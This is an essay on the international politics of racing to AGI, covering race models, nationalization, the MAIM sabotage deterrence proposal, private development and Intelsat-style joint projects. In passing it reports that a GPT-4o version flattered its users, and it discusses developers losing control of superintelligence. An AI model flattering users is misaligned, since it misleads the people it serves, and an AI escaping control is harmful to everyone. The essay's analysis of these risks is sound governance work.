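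In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish test scores for most new models and closely watch each other's scores, so they are probably nearer the bottom row of the table.

Sarah Kreps has reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on whether speed or uncertainty is the greater danger, and Kreps thinks it is uncertainty. In her view, states are most likely to blunder into a crisis during a long period when nobody can tell how close a rival is to AGI. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would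 prefer fast development that is open enough for governments to follow one another's progress.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh that gives another argument against secrecy. In the model, two firms advance towards a safety limit that rises over time, and both suffer if there is a disaster. They may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They also find it harder to keep to a moderate pace if they can hide their capabilities from each other.

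These results are compatible. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and cannot negotiate, so they can learn only how close a rival is, which tempts them to cut corners. Governments might also learn that a rival is holding back, which would give them a reason to hold back too, if they could verify the rival's restraint. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

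### What nationalization would change

Governments that merged their labs into national projects would change every quantity in the model. There would be fewer teams, which usually makes disaster less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites another recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that supports this. In that model, when an industry splits into more competitors, they spend more of a fixed pool of resources on speed.

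National projects would probably be more hostile to each other than competing companies are. If one American lab loses to another, it loses money and prestige, but its staff can find other jobs and nobody expects the winner to conquer them. A government that believes AGI will be decisive fears that a foreign rival could use it to conquer its country.

The formula for teams that know everyone's capability shows how these two effects compete. If μ is 2 and five labs have an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 45%. Replacing them with two national projects would reduce the risk to 23% if enmity stayed the same, but only to 42% if enmity rose to 1. If the five labs had an enmity of only 0.25, their risk would be 27%, and two national projects with an enmity of 1 would raise it to 42%. Nationalization would then reduce the risk only if enmity between the two governments stayed below about 0.6.

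Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another.

Nationalization's effect on a country's lead is hard to predict. A government that pooled its country's chips and researchers might pull well ahead. It might also lose its best staff and slow the rest down with security rules, as jhallard's account of a forced takeover suggests. A foreign rival that saw the merger would probably mobilize too, or try harder to steal the results.

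Secrecy would almost certainly increase. In the model, secrecy lowers the risk. Two projects with an enmity of 1 have a 42% risk if they know each other's capabilities and a 33% risk if each knows only its own. But the model doesn't account for how secrecy reduces trust and outside scrutiny.

Nationalization could make disaster more or less likely, depending mainly on whether the added enmity outweighs the benefit of having fewer teams, and on whether the leader's lead grows. A national project would be safer than competing labs if it had a long lead over a rival that did not greatly fear it, but more dangerous if it frightened a capable rival into starting its own programme and that programme stayed close behind.

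### How haste makes AI less safe

In Armstrong's model, safety is a single number that teams can raise or lower. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith to explain what happens inside a project. A developer has a safety range, which covers the AI systems it knows how to handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety research extends the range, and evaluators try to measure how close the frontier is to the edge of the range.

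This only works if someone can stop when the evaluators find that the next model would be out of range. In a race, stopping may mean losing, so a project may continue despite a correct warning. Much of today's safety research produces such warnings, and it loses most of its value if nobody can act on them.

Racing makes AI less safe even if nobody ignores a warning. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it for safety work, before a more capable one replaces it.

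People who favour racing reasonably reply that slower AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying it, and capable models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But some of the necessary work is political, such as passing laws or persuading the loser of a race not to start a war, and better models do not speed up legislatures or negotiations much.

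There is some evidence that AI companies cut corners when they race commercially. Miles Brundage, in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reported in 2025 that labs were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months. He allows that better procedures explain part of the change. They don't seem to explain all of it, because companies were not also fixing more of the known faults before release. OpenAI, for example, had recently had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

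In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when it would end. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In Armstrong's model, the same temptation forces the leader to take risks. However, players in an experiment have much less to lose than governments do.

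A race also gives politicians an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the US would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

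Most of this evidence is about companies. A national project would not need to please customers or investors, and its managers could order a delay that no single company would risk. But they would still have to explain to a president or party leader why they were letting a foreign rival catch up.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Many people who think a race is inevitable are, knowingly or not, describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

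The prisoner's dilemma figures below are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing. The trust dilemma figures are Katzke and Futerman's. Each pair lists the American payoff first. The ranking of the payoffs matters much more than their exact size.

| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| The United States races, China holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
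| The United States holds back, China races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back in the prisoner's dilemma, but 2 by racing and 10 by holding back in the trust dilemma. If China races, the United States does better by racing in both games. The trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries race and one in which neither does.

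Katzke and Futerman rate winning alone so low because the project might provoke an attack or its makers might lose control of the AI. They think the argument for racing also implies a high risk of losing control. A superintelligence could outclass every other military and AI system only if its abilities grew very suddenly, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it.

They also warn of a coup inside the winning country. Whoever commanded a controlled superintelligence (a company, a project leader or part of the security services) would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country and could seize power much more easily. An American project meant to protect democracy might therefore end democracy in the United States.

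In a trust dilemma, holding back can be a country's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's figures, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If both countries saw the payoffs this way, a modest amount of trust would prevent a race.

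The main objection is that governments may not see the payoffs this way. A US president whose advisers say that superintelligence can be controlled and that China would not dare to attack may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. The United States would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true dangers were. China might hold back in a trust dilemma, but it would have to race if it thought the United States preferred winning to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's argument could therefore prevent a race only if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other did.

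A hypothetical example from the paper shows how hard it could be to dissuade a government from racing. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20%, so a government that cares most about its own survival will race. Changing that decision would require reducing the 20%, for example through an agreement that the United States trusted.

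Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma more cautiously. They lower the payoff for racing from 2 to 1 if the rival also races, because haste is dangerous, and from 4 to 3 if the rival does not, because victory may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does.

That is only barely true. With the new figures, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back, as long as its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer this in two ways. They suspect that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, which would lower the payoffs for racing further. They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race,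 so it shouldn't treat the rival's choice as fixed.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a mathematical model from RAND of what determines which of the two games countries are in. In the model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a benefit B, which is normally smaller.

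If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the countries have the same information and agree on all these quantities.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game if c is larger. The coordination game has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma.

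Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would have had at the baseline pace. If c is 40, a country that expects its rival to keep to the baseline pace gets 60 by doing the same and 44 by accelerating.

Both countries might still accelerate when c is 40. Once one has accelerated, both face the full harm whatever the other does, so the other has nothing more to lose by speeding up. This result assumes that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, which is doubtful. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among the model's limitations. If a second reckless project added much to the danger, a country might have good reason to stay careful even when its rival was racing.

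In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can last even if the prize for finishing first is large, as long as the baseline pace earns better returns than racing and AGI seems far away. There is reason to doubt both conditions, because a company that releases a strong model early usually gains customers, and governments that worry about a race tend to expect AGI soon.

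Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until governments can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Their algebra alone does not establish this, because they put no real-world values on A, B or c. The conclusion also depends on a judgement about how governments currently see the prize and the danger. That judgement seems fair for the United States, where officials have said much more in public about the prize than about the danger.

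### How each government misreads the other

In all of these models, what each side believes about the other matters a great deal, and the American and Chinese governments have many reasons to be pessimistic about each other. An analyst in The Cairo Review describes how each country mistakes the other's partial control of its AI companies for a military programme.

Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will override a private company's principles once AI becomes strategically important. They can also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board, and to American executives who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. An executive may mean the comparison as a plea for caution, but a Chinese official who assumes that the labs and the government work together may take it as a statement of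 American intentions. President Trump has offered little reassurance with his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Many American analysts, for their part, think the Chinese government has so much influence over the country's companies that its labs are already effectively state-owned. Both readings are partly true, but they leave out the commercial motives, internal disputes and improvisation that explain much of what the two governments have done.

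The misreading can reinforce itself. Suppose the US government restricts a model because it might help hackers. The Chinese government concludes that the model is a weapon and tightens its supervision of Chinese labs. American officials then cite that supervision as evidence of a Chinese military programme and ask for more control over their own labs. Both governments could be sincere and acting defensively at every step, and still move closer to the national projects they feared.

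The Manhattan Project shows how far a government can go because of a mistaken belief about a rival. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb drove much of the early American and British effort. In 1942, the German army decided that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and the German programme remained small. The Allies did not discover this until late 1944, when American investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project was enormous by then, and it continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there would be no German bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

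The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and nobody outside Germany could see what they were doing with it. Underestimating Germany could have been far worse than overestimating it. It is more troubling that the Americans continued the project after learning that they had overestimated Germany. They also unintentionally helped another competitor, the Soviet Union, which was officially an ally but was stealing the project's secrets.

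It is not clear that China is racing towards AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that nobody was yet in a full race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme to beat China could prompt China to start racing. But as with Chinese military work, a lack of public evidence does little to show that China is not already doing so.

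### Would the winner dominate?

Countries would race because they fear that the first to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. They imagine AI progress as a long series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that, at some level, an AI could defeat any rival a single level behind. It may be more realistic to think that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A country would then need a large lead to gain a decisive advantage.

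Large leads may be hard to get. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Followers can train models on a leading model's answers, or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level can stop a determined state. A rival that still could not keep up might sabotage the leader's data centres.

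Better AI also takes time to become military power. Militaries need large numbers of drones, missiles and ships, and even designs from a superintelligence would have to be built in factories. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with very advanced AI could not safely disarm a nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan before risking nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

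The usual reply is that AI systems may start to improve themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but point out that such rapid improvement would also make a government more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case it would not dominate anyone.

None of this rules out a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

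If leaders came to doubt that the winner would dominate, enmity in Armstrong's sense would fall, because losing would no longer look like the end of their country. But one of the main reasons for doubt is that followers catch up quickly, which also means the lead is small. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity (Δ/e), so if both halved, the race would be just as dangerous as before.

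## Why not win the race, deter the rival or leave AGI to companies?

A government that fears an AGI race could try to win it by a wide margin, threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, or leave AGI to private companies. It could do any of these without a rival's agreement. But a leader may lose its lead or use it for something other than safety, sabotage would probably only delay a determined rival, and companies race too.

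### Winning by a safe margin

People who argue for winning the race assume that someone will soon build superintelligence and could use it to dominate everyone else. In that case it matters a great deal who builds it, and a democracy seems less likely than a dictatorship to abuse so much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first.

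Aschenbrenner also argues in Situational Awareness that a lead would help with safety. A country that is a year ahead could postpone a training run for three months to investigate an alarming test result and still finish first. He calls this "breathing room". To get it, he wants the West to pool its best scientists, use every chip it can find and build the biggest data centres in the United States. The race model partly supports him, since the leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows.

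A lead could also give the leading country bargaining power. Aschenbrenner wants the United States, backed by a coalition of democracies, to set up a nonproliferation regime that would stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to make new weapons. The United States would enforce it if necessary. A government that is sure to lose the race gives up less by accepting limits, especially if the leader offers it a share of the benefits.

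However, the plan doesn't ensure that the leader will use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when they hear that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what they should do, and he admits he isn't confident a government project would handle such decisions well. A three-month delay would use up most of a four-month lead.

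The precedents are discouraging. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to the safety team Aschenbrenner worked on. The company broke that promise, according to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and disbanded the team in 2024.

Theft is a more immediate problem. Aschenbrenner himself says that if China or North Korea can copy the weights, American precautions won't matter, because everyone will depend on the thief's precautions. He proposes vetting researchers thoroughly, monitoring them constantly, limiting their freedom to leave and guarding the data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that labs could reach the highest levels of security within a few months. Whoever leads the race might therefore have to use some of that lead to improve security before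 using any to improve safety.

A thief would still need chips and skilled staff to run and improve a stolen model, so theft might shorten a lead without ending it. But a shortened lead would be a much weaker basis for a long pause than Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

Finishing first may also matter less than what happens afterwards. RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if it copes better with the accidents and disruption AI causes.

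### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one country dominance, in the hope that no country would think such a project worth starting.

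The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's project before the rival finished its superintelligence, so deterrence would not depend on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A state would start with mild measures, such as covertly spoiling a training run. If these failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any stage.

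Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that states will want to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and even America's allies would worry that the developers might lose control of it. Governments would be safer discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, and allowing some inspections, than leaving frightened generals to improvise. MAIM would only have to work for some years, until states had a more reliable way to check on each other. It could also be useful against a country that raced anyway, because that country would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

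For the threat to work, a state has to see how close its rival is to superintelligence. It can find data centres and track chip purchases, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that better algorithms could be equally important, and these are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less hardware than leading American models. Spies could miss a breakthrough like that, or they could see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to build a superintelligence.

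Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters hope that states will obtain them by threatening sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks this is circular. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it could detect only with the inspections it is trying to obtain.

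The rival must also know which activity would trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion" as the red line, meaning that a large number of AI systems do AI research with no human help. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a much clearer red line. Automation of research increases gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a red line at intelligence recursion is dangerously close to superintelligence and leaves little time to react. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. One thought that the more concrete a red line was, the less it had to do with the real danger.

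Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This comparison only partly answers the critics, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a foreign government might not know when a lab's AI systems no longer needed its researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in most forecasts, recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act if the forecasts are right.

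The saboteur must also be able to disable the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is currently possible, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily and most labs have poor security. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks forced the data centres offline and disrupted banking and payments. According to Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The Conversation (2026) describes such buildings as large, relatively fragile and without dedicated air defences.

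But disabling a superpower's whole AI industry is much harder than disabling three commercial data centres. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Covert sabotage may do even less. If someone spoils a model's training, developers can go back to a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but did not stop it.

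Threatening to delay a country's project through sabotage might not deter it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country threatened with sabotage may therefore as well continue. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence is worth 50 times what the project would cost. Sabotage would then have to succeed more than 98% of the time to make the project not worth attempting. The figure would be lower if the government also feared losing control of its AI, but to deter a confident government, a rival would probably have to threaten something more valuable than the project.

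That makes it harder to keep a conflict limited. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with growing paranoia and may start a war because of a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if labs become good at stopping cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals will only be able to threaten to bomb them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is true of the temptation to attack, but a declared policy of sabotage would also encourage armed forces to prepare for it and make it embarrassing for leaders to hold back.

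MAIM also conflicts with the plan to win by a safe margin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that under MAIM, labs need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but little enough that rival states can still watch and sabotage their work. A country that protected its weights as well as Aschenbrenner wants would be much harder to deter.

Some critics of MAIM would change its threat, while others would drop it. MIRI suggests much earlier red lines, such as making advanced chips or amassing them in data centres. These activities are easier to see and stop, but governments would have to give up or postpone some of AI's benefits. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI, hides and protects its facilities and prepares society for AI-assisted attacks.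 Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to concentrate on withstanding shocks, however fast AI progresses. Mazarr's plan is less provocative than MAIM, but it relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, protected power grids and promises of restraint might not be enough.

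### Leaving AGI to companies

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government ownership of AI companies and smaller state shareholdings. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will succeed, and that competing companies find out by trying them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. Thierer thinks this would harm innovation and free speech, and would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and regulations. This is a good argument for variety and growth, but it does less to answer worries about a race, in which fast progress is part of the danger.

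In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in *Lawfare*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret government project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI. They blame nuclear power's slow growth partly on its association with nuclear weapons, although by their count nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They also think a Manhattan Project would encourage a militarized race that the United States might lose, because AGI development needs huge amounts of electricity and construction, and China is good at providing both. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

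Chessen and Martell propose an open, civilian government programme modelled on Apollo, rather than leaving AGI to companies. It would fund safety research, energy and the spread of AI through the economy. Their argument is more against secrecy and military control than against a large role for the state.

The most detailed plan for private AGI is *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the race model. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including America's rivals. A single country might own up to 20% of a company. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and the company might sell those only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from developing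 or releasing unsafe models. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Bostrom suggests several ways to make that promise credible. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where the US government couldn't easily seize them. A group of foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys to its American data centres, which would run only as long as enough of the countries kept sending approval. Two-thirds of them would have to withhold approval to shut the company down.

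Bostrom expects rivals to race less desperately if they own part of the project they are racing against. In the race model's terms, their enmity would fall because they would share in the winner's profits and have some say in its decisions. He also thinks his proposal would be fairer than nationalization, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates that an American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide today.

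Shares probably wouldn't reassure a rival very much. They might make up for lost profits, but a Chinese government that owned a fifth of the company would still have to worry about what the American armed forces could do with AGI. Bostrom concedes that the US government might restrict exports of the best models, and that owning shares would not currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects. It might only make them hurry a little less.

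The plan also relies on the United States to restrain itself, though it would gain more than any other government from breaking its promises. It already restricts foreign investment in sensitive companies, and its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests how it might treat a company whose terms it disliked. It seems unlikely to give China a large stake in its most important AI company, let alone shared control of an off switch.

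Even if governments stayed out, companies would race each other. Aschenbrenner uses this as an argument for nationalization, and Bostrom accepts that a careful developer is less able to pause when others are close behind. There are signs of this problem. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. A month earlier, Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. The company had just said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in its safety framework. Coxon is only one person, and Bilge writes for a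 group that campaigns against superintelligence, but their complaints fit the earlier evidence that labs have been cutting testing time.

Bostrom's model allows for a single company, which would not have to race against others in the same country. But the government would have to create that monopoly by merging competitors or refusing them licences, which Bostrom acknowledges could amount to soft nationalization. The better reply to the objection is that a government can regulate companies without running them. If Congress required every American lab to spend three more months on testing, none would lose ground to another, though they might lose ground to China.

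### Which answers leave room for cooperation

Private development is the easiest of these approaches to combine with international cooperation. If governments agreed on limits, each could impose them on its own companies by law, and Bostrom expects states could add arms control agreements to his model. A strictly free-market approach would leave less room for such agreements. Thierer describes calls for a global ban on AI development as extreme and would presumably oppose an agreement to stop development at a certain level of capability.

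Deterrence could also support cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept inspections more readily if they fear sabotage, and that the same threat could enforce an agreement. But governments can't adopt MAIM and also promise, as Mazarr suggests, never to attack each other's AI projects.

Trying to win the race is compatible with an alliance of democracies, but hardly with an agreement between rivals. The United States could trade part of its lead for Chinese restraint only if it were willing to stop short of dominance. Amodei has long wanted democracies to stay ahead, and now also wants to slow down. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes Amodei's September 2026 essay, which calls for democracies to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible".

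## Could a coalition of countries develop AGI jointly?

Governments have shared the cost and control of strategically important technologies before, so a coalition could probably develop AGI jointly if its members wanted to. Those members would then have no reason to race one another. But the most detailed proposals give the leading role to the United States or its allies, and China would be outside the project or have little say in it. A joint project might therefore end some rivalries but worsen the most dangerous one, between the United States and China.

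### Why partners would not race each other

Countries that own the same AI project cannot overtake one another. They see the same test results, and none of them gains an advantage over the others if the project skips a test.

A coalition would end few races directly, because the countries most likely to join the United States in one, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, have no national AGI programmes racing against the American labs. It would help mainly in two other ways. Members could forbid all other frontier training on their territory, which would stop American companies from racing each other. They could also pool their chips, money and researchers, which would put them further ahead of China.

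A longer lead makes the leader safer only if its rival's fear grows by a smaller proportion than the lead does. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a coalition that increased its lead by 50% would be no safer if enmity also rose by 50%.

### Intelsat and CERN as precedents

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The research group Forethought thinks Intelsat is a useful model for AGI, which would also have mainly commercial uses but great strategic importance. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and an imposed system would have been poor propaganda.

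A country's votes depended on how much it used the network, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

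Members invested in Intelsat and got satellite service, financial returns and free access to its inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. By 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The negotiations were quick, partly because the United States dealt with a small group and kept the United Nations out. In return for favourable terms at the start, it promised to renegotiate them later. The new agreement took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes and took management away from COMSAT.

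An AGI project could copy Intelsat's weighted votes, temporary first agreement and hiring of private companies, but the promise to renegotiate would be harder to copy. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The first country to build superintelligence might instead see its lead grow, and nobody could easily make it give up votes. Armed forces also built their own classified satellites and left Intelsat mostly to civilians, but they are unlikely to leave AGI to civilians.

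CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better precedent for sharing costs than for sharing power. European countries founded it because particle accelerators had become too expensive, first for universities and then for small states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that CERN built its accelerators one at a time, so its members could see how one worked before paying for a bigger one. A joint AI project could likewise start with one data centre and one training run.

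Each CERN member has one vote and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. If the United States supplied most of the chips for a joint AGI project, it would hardly accept one vote among many. CERN's research also has little military use, so rival states can work together there much more easily. Belfield thinks an AGI project shared by the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, largely because of the risk of espionage.

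### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat's rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), with two main aims. The first is to give the project a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a while, so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. The second is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, because that country, or whoever ran it, could become a world dictator.

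The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the "Five Eyes" alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. They would also have to let the project check that they were not training a model to automate AI research.

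The project would hire one or more of the existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks the trade-off is worth it if the developers can then stop and start as needed.

Members would pay for the project by buying shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies, though companies would get no votes.

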